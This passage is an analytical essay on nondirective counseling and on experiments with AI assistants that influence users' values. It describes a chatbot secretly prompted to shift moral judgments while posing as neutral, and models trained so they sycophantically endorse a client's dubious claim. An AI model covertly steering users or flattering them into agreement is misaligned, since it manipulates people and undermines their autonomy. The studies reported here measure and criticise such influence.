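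A single test can serve more than one of these purposes. Sequencing a sick child's genome may explain the illness and also tell the parents how likely they are to have another affected child. Eichinger and colleagues found the legal distinction less clear in practice than in the law. Geneticists they interviewed for their 2023 article disagreed about whether the requirement applied to the conversation before a diagnostic test. A court could easily establish that a counseling session took place but would have much more trouble establishing that it was nondirective, particularly since the geneticists who must obey the law don't agree on what "nondirective" means.

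German professional guidelines moved toward nondirective counseling, while the American debate moved away from it. *Non-directivity as a guiding category in human genetic counselling* compares the German society's guidelines from 1996, 2007 and 2011 and finds growing acceptance of the approach. Germany's history of eugenics may help explain this, since several geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed gave it as a reason their field kept the rule when other fields didn't.

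The older rule remains strongest for decisions about having children. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer describe it as particularly well established there, and some German and Swiss geneticists considered reproduction the only area where it applied. Doctors can tell a couple how likely a child is to have cystic fibrosis and how long people with it tend to live, but they have no medical measure of whether the couple should have that child.

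### Results that doctors can act on

The case for recommendations is much stronger when a result points to an effective treatment, which the patient can still decline. In *An Ethical Framework for Genetic Counseling in the Genomic Era* (2019), Jamal, Schupmann and Berkman asked whether, and how far, counselors may make *normative recommendations*, or statements about what a client ought to do. In the NSGC Perspectives interview *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, Jamal said counselors should not be shy about using their expertise when it is relevant and a course of action is clearly in the patient's best interest. She mentioned cancer genetics, where patients receive a large amount of genomic data and need clear recommendations, and said colleagues in heart genetics felt the same way.

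The same three writers argued in *Re-examining the Ethics of Genetic Counselling in the Genomic Era* (2020) that the field had put too much weight on autonomy and should balance it against other principles, mainly beneficence, the duty to do the patient good. *The role of beneficence in clinical genetics* had already argued that counselors should sometimes try to persuade clients, which goes further than making a recommendation and letting them refuse it.

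Some geneticists already practice this way. One told Eichinger and colleagues that being nondirective about tumors or spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that doctors can now treat, would go against his or her conscience. Another compared a genetic test for an acutely ill newborn to an X-ray, which doctors are expected to recommend for a broken leg.

But "a clear medical response" may cover only part of what a client has to decide. Suppose a healthy woman learns that she carries a harmful BRCA1 variant, which greatly raises her risk of breast cancer. She can have frequent scans or have her breasts removed. To use invented numbers, if 98 of every 100 well-informed women in her position would want at least the scans, a counselor who recommends them can lead at most two of the 100 away from what they would have chosen. If only 50 would want the surgery, recommending it could lead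 up to 50 away from their choice. A recommendation is therefore safest when almost everyone who understood the facts would choose the same thing, so the counselor can recommend scans and still be nondirective about surgery in the same session.

### Learning about a disease nobody can prevent

Huntington disease is the opposite case. A person with an affected parent usually has a 1 in 2 chance of having inherited it. They can find out from a test decades before symptoms appear, but doctors can't prevent or cure the disease. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, consider nondirectiveness more useful here than shared decision-making. They say shared decision-making suits choices between options that are about equally good medically. In the predictive clinic, having the test and not having it lead to very different lives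 for the patient, but the choice hardly affects the counselor.

People who decline the test can change their minds later, but people who get bad news can't stop knowing it. This difference explains the preference better than the counselor's small stake, which can't be the whole reason because surgeons don't have to live with the results of their operations either. A counselor who helped make the decision would share responsibility for it only formally. However, Doheny and colleagues give this preference as background to their study, drawing on earlier work by Angus Clarke, and they did not compare the two methods.

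Clarke co-wrote both this paper and the 2000 article on shared decision-making with Elwyn and Gray. In 1991 he had dismissed nondirectiveness in prenatal testing. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because his earlier objection was to what offering a test implies, and many people in the Huntington clinics had come because they already wanted to know.

Doheny and colleagues observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk, in England and Wales between 2018 and 2020, and focused on the 11 sessions held before the test. They examined *authenticity*, meaning roughly that the decision is the patient's own and that he or she will stand by it if the news is bad. Counselors explored this with open questions. They asked Harry whether, after so many conversations with friends, the decision still felt like his. Kate, a minor, said that a bad result would be a reason to live life to the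 full. Her counselor asked whether she couldn't do that anyway. She admitted that she could, and that she had no particular reason and just wanted to know.

Nondirective counseling of this kind involves more than reciting the facts and sitting back. Eichinger and colleagues quote Clarke's warning that patients may feel abandoned by a counselor who is merely neutral. But the questioning mostly challenged people who wanted the test, since they had to explain why, wait, and come back, while anyone who didn't want it could stay at home. John, who had to account for every penny, had lost £60 in a week by attending. Susan's counselor suggested in a letter that she might postpone the test because her mother had recently died, although they hadn't discussed this.

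So the process was not neutral in practice, because it made one choice harder than the other. There is good reason for that when the choice is irreversible, but it can also go wrong, as it may have with Rebecca, a young mother whose father was getting worse. She said she wanted to "get it over and done with," and the counselor recommended more counseling before the test. Doheny and colleagues suspect that her relatives needed her result to plan for a future without her, and that the counselor paid too little attention to this because the clinic focused on her as an individual. Fourteen of the 15 patients went on to have the test, so the questions evidently didn't deter many of them. However, the researchers describe this group as unusual, and the study had no comparison group of patients who weren't questioned.

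### Directing how clients work

Person-centered therapists had no medical facts to base recommendations on, so they argued about method instead. Some became *process-directive*, guiding how clients explore a problem but letting clients decide what to talk about. Gendlin taught people to notice how a problem feels in the body and wait for words that fit the feeling. Leslie Greenberg, Laura Rice and Robert Elliott combined Rogers's empathy with exercises, many of them from Gestalt therapy. They called this process-experiential therapy, and it is now known as emotion-focused therapy.

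In a typical exercise, a man says that he is lazy and will never finish his degree. The therapist invites him to move to another chair and speak as the voice that calls him lazy, then return to his own chair and answer it. In Lietaer's terms, the therapist directs the form but not the content, because the therapist chooses the exercise while the man supplies all the words and decides whether to finish the degree.

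Brodley argued in 1990 that client-centered and experiential therapy were two different therapies. Therapists who know which exercise a client needs have taken back the expert's role that Rogers gave up. Those who share Grant's view that therapists owe clients nondirectiveness out of respect have the same objection, though they could still help with an exercise if the client asked for one. An exercise can also influence the content of a session. In a two-chair exercise, if the voice in the other chair says "You owe your parents a visit," the client may start to treat an ordinary duty as an attack on himself, because the exercise has cast that voice as his critic.

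Two experiments compared the approaches. In *Experiential Therapy of Depression* (1998), Greenberg and Jeanne Watson randomly assigned 34 depressed clients to client-centered therapy, either alone or with the exercises added. Depression had improved about equally in both groups by the end of therapy and six months later, but clients who did the exercises improved more in self-esteem and in their relationships. Rhonda Goldman, Greenberg and Lynne Angus repeated the comparison with 38 clients in 2006, and this time depression also improved more in clients who did the exercises. These results call for caution because Greenberg helped invent the therapy that did better and both studies were small. If the results are right, they support therapists who see nondirectiveness as a means to growth. They have little bearing on Grant's view, which doesn't depend on better results, and they don't show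 whether the exercises pushed clients toward particular decisions.

### What each remedy gives up

Counselors who tell clients their opinion give up neutral conduct in the hope that clients can make allowances for that opinion. Experiments outside counseling suggest that people aren't very good at this. In a 2002 study by Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues, people who read about imaginary medical choices tended to follow a doctor's recommendation even when another option was better for their health. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A counselor with a sincere opinion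 differs from an adviser with a financial incentive, but telling clients that an opinion is her own may not keep it from influencing them too much.

Asking before advising keeps the counselor's conduct neutral until the client agrees to hear more. Counselors trained in motivational interviewing often do this with a question such as "Would it help if I told you what I think?" The client's permission may not mean much if refusing feels rude, or if the client believes the counselor controls access to a test. Trials of motivational interviewing have tested the whole method, so they can't show what asking permission contributes.

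Counselors who match their directiveness to the stakes and to medical consensus deliberately give up all three kinds of neutrality in some cases. A doctor who recommends treatment for a newborn wants the parents to accept it, says so, and hopes the advice will work. High stakes alone are a poor guide, because they are as much a reason to stay out of a decision about abortion as to insist on treating the baby. Professional consensus isn't enough either. Most professionals in Marteau's survey would have counseled parents toward ending a pregnancy with anencephaly, but agreeing about the prognosis didn't make them experts on what the parents should value. Clinical trials can show whether a treatment works, but they don't show whether counselors can reliably tell which decisions call for a recommendation, and the surveys give some reason to doubt that they can.

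Supervision from recordings doesn't require counselors to give up any kind of neutrality. It is also the only one of these remedies that could reveal influence the counselor hasn't noticed. The best evidence that it can change how counselors respond comes from training in motivational interviewing, which teaches them to steer clients. In a trial published in 2004, William Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 140 addiction professionals to different ways of learning the method. Those who received feedback on recordings of their work, individual coaching or both became more skilled than those who only attended a workshop. Supervisors could presumably use the same feedback to make counselors more even-handed, though the trial didn't test that.

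A supervisor who watched the Cape Town consultation, for instance, could have shown the counselor how often she returned to a decision the client had already made. To find out whether this habit changed what her other clients decided, the supervisor would also need to compare their decisions with those of similar clients who saw another counselor.

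## Experiments with AI assistants told not to recommend

Comparing one counselor's clients with similar clients of another can take years. Such comparisons are much quicker when the counselor is replaced by a *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can give the model the same instructions in every session, assign people to it at random and keep everything it writes. Some have used these models to test whether an assistant that gives no advice still influences people.

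### A thinking partner that may not give advice

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, recruited 200 American adults online and took each of them through three rounds. In every round, participants read a dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person, and answered a questionnaire about their own values. These were the dilemmas:

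- Someone can take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay where they are, in a city they and their partner like.
- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away. He pays half the rent at home and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and the family is running short of money.

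Each dilemma sets a person's own interests against the needs or wishes of others. Participants had no AI in the first and third rounds. In the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with an AI assistant before writing their advice, 50 each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The researchers gave all three models the same hidden instructions, or *prompt*. It described the model as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them." It also barred the model from advocating values, without naming any specific ones. Every conversation began with the same prewritten question about what was worth weighing, so the model could not start by agreeing with the participant's existing view. Participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

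The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same window, under the same "Thinking partner" label. Its material came from the three models, which had restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The assistant's instructions were neutral in that they gave it no outcome to promote. It is less certain that its replies were neutral, because Rahman and colleagues do not report having anyone rate them for balance. An assistant can obey a ban on recommendations and still write three sentences about a career and one about a partner.

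### Scoring personal against social focus

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people to whom something matters, such as success or helping friends, and asks respondents how much each one is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues divided its 57 descriptions into three sets of 19 and used one set per round, so nobody saw the same description twice. The answers produce four scores:

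- *openness to change*, which covers independence, new experiences and pleasure
- *self-enhancement*, which covers success, power and wealth
- *conservation*, which covers security, tradition and following rules
- *self-transcendence*, which covers care for other people and the wider world

Schwartz groups the first two as personal focus and the last two as social focus. The study's main measure is the difference between them:

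(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of descriptions behind each score. Someone who averages 4.5 on openness, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4.0 on conservation and 4.8 on self-transcendence gets 4.07 − 4.40, or −0.33, a slight lean toward social focus. Marking every answer one point higher would give the same result, so the measure reflects people's priorities and not a tendency to give high ratings.

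All four groups began on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, those who had chatted had moved toward personal focus by more than the readers had:

| Model | Extra shift toward personal focus | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size, *d*, is the shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differed at the start. A *d* of 0.5 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. All three shifts remained significant after a correction for testing several models. They are in the same range as the effects from earlier experiments where psychologists deliberately tried to change people's values.

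Most of the change was in self-enhancement. Participants who had chatted described themselves as more like someone who values success and power, but they did not report caring much less about other people.

A shift of this size could affect close decisions. Suppose, unrealistically, that people would take the job in another city whenever their score was above zero. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of −0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.84, about 33 in 100 would take it. Adding 0.38 to everyone's score would raise that to 50 in 100. But real decisions depend on much more than this score, and Rahman and colleagues did not record which option participants recommended. They measured the values people reported just after giving advice, which doesn't show that the advice itself leaned further toward personal interests.

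### Three models, one direction

The three chat groups moved in nearly the same direction, with average movements within about 10 degrees of one another on Schwartz's circle of values. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because all three groups were compared with the same 50 readers, and an unusual group of readers would have made every model look influential. But the chat groups also moved by similar amounts when each was compared only with its own starting point, and the readers moved about a third as far and in a different direction.

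Rahman and colleagues suggest that users picked up a leaning toward certain values that the models share. Other researchers have found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. If so, the shift would resemble value convergence in therapy. But their study did not measure the models' values, so it can't show that users moved toward them. Some earlier evidence also fits this explanation poorly. Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave Schwartz's questionnaire to an older generation of models in 2024, and the models put less weight than people do on achievement and power, the values that rose among the people who chatted.

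The assistants may have sided with the person who had the problem. The 18-year-old wants to be a trainer and the 23-year-old has already signed a lease, so helping either of them get what he wants means favoring personal interests. Researchers could test this by telling the same stories from the other side. If participants read a letter from the stepfather, or from a parent who can't manage without the 23-year-old's help, an assistant that sides with the letter writer should move participants toward social focus.

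It's also possible that the models' words had little effect. The people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the readers did, and they had to put their own thoughts into words. They may also have discussed considerations missing from the fixed text, which only restated what was in the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report. A useful extra group would have spent the same time answering a few fixed questions, such as "What matters most to this person?", without an AI. If that group had shifted just as much, the cause would be reflection, and a human counselor who asked good questions might have the same effect.

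### Gone by the next task

In the third round, which took about six minutes, participants wrote advice about a new dilemma without AI and answered the last set of descriptions. By the end, the difference between each chat group and the readers was close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08.

The chat groups' scores did not return fully to their starting level. They fell by 0.20 to 0.27 between the second and third rounds, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the readers' rise. The readers' scores may have risen gradually because they thought about one dilemma after another, or because they repeatedly answered questions about values.

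Because the shift disappears, talking to an assistant for ten minutes probably won't make a person more ambitious for good. But it could still affect the decision under discussion, because people often decide during the conversation or just after it. A woman who accepts a job offer that evening may do so while the shift is at its strongest.

The study also can't separate the effect of time from the effect of a new topic, because participants never went back to the dilemma they had discussed. Their priorities may have returned to normal because six minutes had passed, or because they were now thinking about somebody else's family. In the second case, thinking about the original dilemma again could bring the shift back. Researchers could test this by asking people to reconsider the same dilemma the next day and say whether they would change their advice.

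### Traces in the advice

Participants wrote advice that resembled what their own assistant had said. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with what the assistant had said in that person's conversation and in someone else's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. The advice was closer in both wording and meaning to the person's own conversation. People rarely copied phrases, and the longest shared sequence averaged fewer than two significant words.

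Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistants influenced what people wrote, but the participants could also have influenced the assistants. If a participant types that the stepfather is a snob, the assistant will probably mention status in its reply, and the participant may then write about status in the advice. The advice would resemble the assistant's messages because both reflected what the participant already thought. Kopplin's recordings had the same problem, since therapists followed their clients as well as leading them. The assistant's first reply allows a better test because it came before participants had typed anything of their own. If their advice resembled their own assistant's first reply more than the first reply someone else received, they could not have been the source of the resemblance.

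People who echoed their assistant more did not shift their values more. The advice also did not become more alike from person to person. Most of the differences between pieces of advice came from the dilemma, and almost none came from whether the writer had used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or had only read the text. So a researcher who looked only for uniform advice would have missed the shift in values.

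### Users' ratings were no guide

After the second round, participants rated the assistant's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, the quality of its answers, and whether they would use it again. They rated all three models favorably. The ratings did not significantly predict who shifted, so a high rating was not a useful warning of the assistant's influence. Seven ratings together accounted for 7.5 percent of the differences between people, while seven meaningless ratings would be expected to account for about 5 percent by chance in a group of 150.

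This agrees with Michie and colleagues' finding that genetic counseling clients' sense of being steered was unrelated to how much advice raters found in the transcripts. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Rahman and colleagues asked people what they thought of the assistant, not whether it had influenced them. Some participants may have noticed a change in their thinking and still liked the assistant, or liked it for that reason.

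People's opinions may be more informative when an assistant openly gives advice. In experiments for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (not the geneticist who wrote with Jung) had people make a moral decision, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and let them decide again. The two kinds of advice had about the same influence, and people who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. Someone who hears "I think you should tell her" can judge whether that is helpful and accept or reject it, but someone whose assistant has merely talked more about career than about family has no specific recommendation to judge.

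### How far the result extends

Participants gave advice about other people's lives. This let Rahman and colleagues give everyone the same dilemmas, but it doesn't show what happens when someone's own job or marriage is at stake. The influence might be weaker, because people know more about their own lives and have often thought about the problem for weeks. Or it might be stronger, because they talk for longer, reveal more and come back the next day. Assistants may also side with users more often when the conflict is the user's own. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that flattering, overly agreeable AI reduced people's prosocial intentions, which is compatible with a move toward personal focus.

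The study is a preprint, so other researchers may not yet have checked it. In its favor, Rahman and colleagues registered their questions and measures in advance, and all 200 participants completed the questionnaires. Testing three models also partly repeated the experiment, but all three used the same prompt and the same three dilemmas, and the participants came from one country. A second team should repeat the experiment with other dilemmas before anyone concludes that AI assistants in general make people more self-focused.

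### A neutral chatbot as the comparison

Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that a model instructed to stay neutral can still change people's preferences after a short exchange. In that experiment, reported in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defense. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 8, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and had the same accurate facts about the budget. One framed the facts to favor lower spending, for example by talking about what the money could do for schools and health care. Another framed them to favor higher spending, and the third was neutral.

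People who talked to the chatbot slanted toward lower spending ended up wanting less spending than people who talked to the neutral one, and those who talked to the chatbot slanted toward higher spending wanted more. This extends McNeil and colleagues' finding about wording to conversations about politics. A reader who checked the slanted chatbots' statements for accuracy would have found no errors.

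However, this result is weak evidence about whether the neutral chatbot changed anyone's views, because the other two chatbots were measured against it. If all three had also made people half a point more favorable to defense spending, the differences between them would have been the same. A change in the neutral group's answers would be suggestive, but people sometimes change their answers just because they have had time to think. To measure a neutral chatbot's effect, researchers need another group that has no conversation, or one that reads the same facts, as Rahman and colleagues' readers did. Rahman and colleagues' own study therefore supports the claim about neutral prompts better than the study they cite for it.

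Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases. These shares are evidence of a backlash only if they exceed the shares who did the same after using the neutral chatbot, because some people in any group will hold to their view or strengthen it when they answer a second time. A backlash would matter for counseling, since a client who feels pushed might choose the opposite of what the counselor wants.

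Dropouts are another weakness. The analysis excluded 178 of the 514 people recruited because of connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's slant tended to leave early, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was.

### Neutral manner, hidden aim

A chatbot can also sound neutral while it follows instructions to persuade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. The chatbot discussed the act itself in four of these conversations and harmless topics, such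 as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

The moral chatbot had hidden instructions to be an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to covertly shift the user's rating. If someone rated an act above 5, the chatbot was to make it seem less serious, for example by asking about the pressure the manager was under. If the rating was below 5, it was to ask about harm and about other people the act affected. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was to make these points through questions and comparisons, and never openly ask for a different rating.

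This automates what the Swiss geneticist did by challenging parents only when they refused a test. Each of the chatbot's questions might be reasonable, but it steers participants through which questions it asks and which it leaves out. A participant who sees only one side's questions can't easily tell that this is happening.

These were the average ratings at the start, right after the conversation and about two weeks later:

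| Conversation | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants moved toward the view the chatbot was prompted to favor, and the change seemed to last. It did not clearly extend to how much punishment they thought the wrongdoer deserved, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. They found the moral chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but participants could have liked the chatbot and still noticed that it favored a view. The researchers could have asked them whether it seemed to.

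The experiment shows that a neutral manner can hide steering, but this assistant had instructions to persuade, so the result isn't evidence that neutral assistants steer. The chats about pets don't test that either, because the assistant never mentioned the manager and so couldn't influence what people thought of him.

### Ratings that drift toward the middle

Teng and colleagues let the first rating determine the direction of persuasion, which creates a problem because of *regression to the mean*: unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a woman would on average rate the manager's favoritism at 6, but gives it an 8 one morning because she is angry with her own boss. Two weeks later she will probably rate it closer to 6, whoever she has talked to. Since the chatbot always tried to lower high ratings, this drop would look like its effect. The same happens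 in reverse with low ratings.

The main comparison doesn't remove this problem. Some ratings in the harmless conversations started high and others started low, so the falls and rises cancel out and the average hardly changes. Teng and colleagues therefore also split those ratings into ones that started above 5 and ones that started below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of a conversation, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, though it was only just significant in the lenient direction.

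The two-week result is much less secure. To show a lasting effect, Teng and colleagues would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in the two kinds of conversation, using ratings that started equally high. They compared only the change from the second rating to the last. Over the two weeks, the high ratings from the harmless conversations fell significantly, while the ones the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as persistence, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. In an invented example, the chatbot lowers one rating from 7.5 to 7.0, where it stays, while a rating from a harmless conversation is 7.5 both times on the first day and drifts down to 7.1 two weeks later. The chatbot's effect would have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1.

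A rough calculation shows how much regression could explain. If *m* is the average rating, *x* is a person's first rating, and *r* is the correlation between first and later ratings, the later rating should on average be

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

The average first rating was about 6. If the correlation (*r*) between first and later ratings is 0.5, regression to the mean alone should move acts that started at 3.19 to about 4.6, and acts that started at 7.48 to about 6.7. The actual ratings after two weeks were 4.67 and 6.81. This doesn't prove that the effect had vanished, because nobody has reported the correlation. If it was 0.8, regression would explain less than half of each change. Teng and colleagues have the data to settle the question, but until they do, the effect shouldn't be called "lasting".

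Even the immediate effect has another problem. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, except when someone began at exactly 5, and an honest discussion of both sides might do the same. A person who rates an act at 8 has probably thought mostly about what is wrong with it, so a balanced conversation would give her more new excuses than new objections. Miller and Rose found with the decisional balance that even-handed discussion can shift people. So the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden persuasion from the effect of simply discussing the act. A study that chose the direction by coin toss and added a chatbot that really was even-handed about the same acts would answer both objections.

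### Assistants that ask questions

Other researchers have built assistants that help people think instead of advising them. Rahman and colleagues describe several. ProberBot asks people questions while they make investment decisions. ExtendAI has users write out their reasoning first and then adds comments to it, and its developers compared it with an assistant that makes recommendations. Malik Khadar and colleagues built a model that asks people Socratic questions while they label data that people disagree about, and leaves the conclusion to them. Reflecti-Mate adapts its questions to personal decisions and gives no directive advice.

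These designs differ in how much of the material comes from the user. ExtendAI is closest to Rogers in this respect, because users state their reasons before the AI contributes anything. An assistant that answers "What should I weigh?" with a list chooses the subjects, much as a counselor does when deciding which facts are relevant. Rahman and colleagues' participants all began with such a question, so their result may not apply to an assistant that waits for the user's own account.

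Valdemar Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI system turned its explanations into questions than when it simply gave the explanations. That is a good result for a task with a right answer, but it also means that questions alone can move people toward the system's answer. Whether to care for a sibling or move out has no right answer, so an experiment on a reflective assistant needs to record which option people choose as well as how carefully they reason, and to compare their choices with those of people who had no assistant.

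### Training a model not to argue

Rahman and colleagues controlled their assistants only through a prompt. Developers also shape how a model talks by training it further, often on pairs of replies with one marked as better. This training shifts the model toward replies like the better one and away from replies like the worse one.

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied a side effect of this in motivational interviewing, where the counselor does have a goal. When a client argues for carrying on as before, the counselor can fail either by confronting the client with arguments, warnings or orders, or by giving in and dropping the subject. Chen and colleagues took 452 such moments from transcripts of counseling sessions and had three fairly small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write the counselor's next reply.

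Before any training, the models confronted the client in 24 to 60 percent of sampled replies and gave in in less than 10 percent. The researchers then trained each model to avoid confrontation. Another AI system, which didn't know which version had written which reply, judged pairs of replies on 142 moments that the models had not trained on. It decided which reply kept better to the goal and which showed more respect for the client's position. Without any effect of training, each version should win half the time. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained version won:

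| Model | Kept to the goal | Respected the client's position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

After training, all three models were worse at keeping to the goal, and only two were significantly more respectful. In one exchange, a client said he drank five or six beers, but spread over the whole evening. The untrained model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained model was friendlier but accepted a questionable claim, telling him he had a good point because what mattered was how he drank, not the total.

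Being respectful didn't have to make a model worse at keeping to the goal. When Chen and colleagues simply told Qwen3-8B in its prompt how to respond to resistance, it won 81 percent of comparisons on respect, and its loss on keeping to the goal was too small to distinguish from chance. Training the models against the opposite fault, giving in, changed little, apparently because they rarely gave in to begin with.

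An assistant that helps a woman decide about amniocentesis has no goal of this kind to lose, but the same training could still affect it. If it learns that disagreement is a fault, it may agree with whichever way the user leans. It could then tell a woman who is inclined to refuse the test because she has misunderstood the risk that she has a good point. That would feel nondirective to her, but it would favor an option. Chen and colleagues did not study such decisions, and they warn against assuming that their result applies where the client hasn't chosen a goal.

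The measurements also warrant some caution. Each model wrote single replies to old transcripts, and no client responded, so the experiments couldn't show any effect on drinking. Three people with counseling training scored a sample of the replies and agreed only slightly about which ones kept to the goal, partly because one of them scored pushy replies highly. Their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in about three quarters of the comparisons with a clear winner.

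Researchers can study whole conversations without recruiting people by having a language model play the client. However, *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these simulated clients often stop resisting after a few turns and go along with whatever the counselor suggests. A counselor who steered heavily would then look about as successful as one who didn't. Qin and colleagues built a simulated client that resists for longer, which makes it a better test of a counselor's skill. But researchers still have to recruit people with a decision to make if they want to know whether an assistant changes what people decide.

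## What the human record implies for AI systems that assist moral reflection

A *reflection assistant* is an AI system that helps people think through a moral or personal question without deciding it for them. The research on counselors suggests an argument about such systems:

- Trained, well-meaning counselors influence their clients without noticing.
- An assistant, like a counselor, has to choose what to raise, what to reflect and what to leave out.
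- Therefore, where a person's reflection ends may depend on how somebody designed the assistant.

The evidence that counselors steer conversations is strong, but the evidence that they steer clients' decisions is much weaker. Recordings and experiments show that listeners respond selectively and that speakers often follow their lead. Hardly any studies show that this changed what a client later did. King's students rated themselves much as before, and the woman in Cape Town kept to her decision despite her counselor's repeated questions.

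An assistant has to choose which considerations to mention and which to put first. If a man asks whether to move his father, who has dementia, into a care home, it could mention the father's safety, the man's marriage, the cost, or a promise he once made, but it can't mention everything. Rahman and colleagues say that assistants that give no advice also have to choose. An assistant can do so without favoring a side. If it picked considerations at random, it would influence individual users without steering them as a group.

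The conclusion also assumes that the choice of considerations affects what people eventually decide. If the man would eventually think of everything anyway, and give it the same weight, the assistant changes only how he reaches his decision. There is little evidence that the effect lasts. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured faded quickly, though even a brief shift could matter for a contract he signs the same evening.

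### When reflection decides what is right

Some theorists define what people should value as what they would value after ideal reflection. On this view, the influence of an assistant that guides the reflection matters more, because there is no separate answer to check the result against.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, or what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and to act on those wishes where they agreed.

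Fred lacks only one fact, but the man with the ailing father could learn every relevant fact and still be torn. A system that extrapolated his wishes would therefore also have to settle which arguments he imagines hearing, and in what order. Yudkowsky knew that the outcome in such cases might be unpredictable. He called this *spread*, and he wanted the AI to leave options open rather than guess. He also wrote that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, or might all converge. This didn't trouble him much, as long as the result was a good place to live. But he conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Like counselors, programmers could aim to be neutral and still influence the outcome.

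Yudkowsky had a much stricter rule for people who help their friends. They shouldn't act on a guess about what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree once they explained it, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good." If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they shouldn't act on the guess. Rogers would probably have approved of this rule. Yudkowsky thought AI needed different precautions, but current chatbots seem closer to the friend who is helping, since they know a user mainly from what he has typed.

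The essay is also old, and Yudkowsky called it obsolete when he published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the proposal as something to try only if one is extremely confident that one can give an AI complicated goals.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) doubts that ideal reflection has a single result. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he sees the conversion as brainwashing, but afterward he would call it an insight. If his values depend only on what he would conclude after ideal reflection, no further fact determines whether that reflection should include the novel. The order of experiences may also matter, as when someone takes up a philosophy because of whom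 they happened to meet.

His approval afterward wouldn't settle the matter, because a process that changes people's values can also make them approve of the process. Carlsmith considers another test, which treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. By this test, an assistant would be suspect if it could lead the same man to either decision about his father just by choosing different questions. But the test is too strict for everyday life, since most people who grow fond of their hometown would have grown fond of a different one if they had grown up there.

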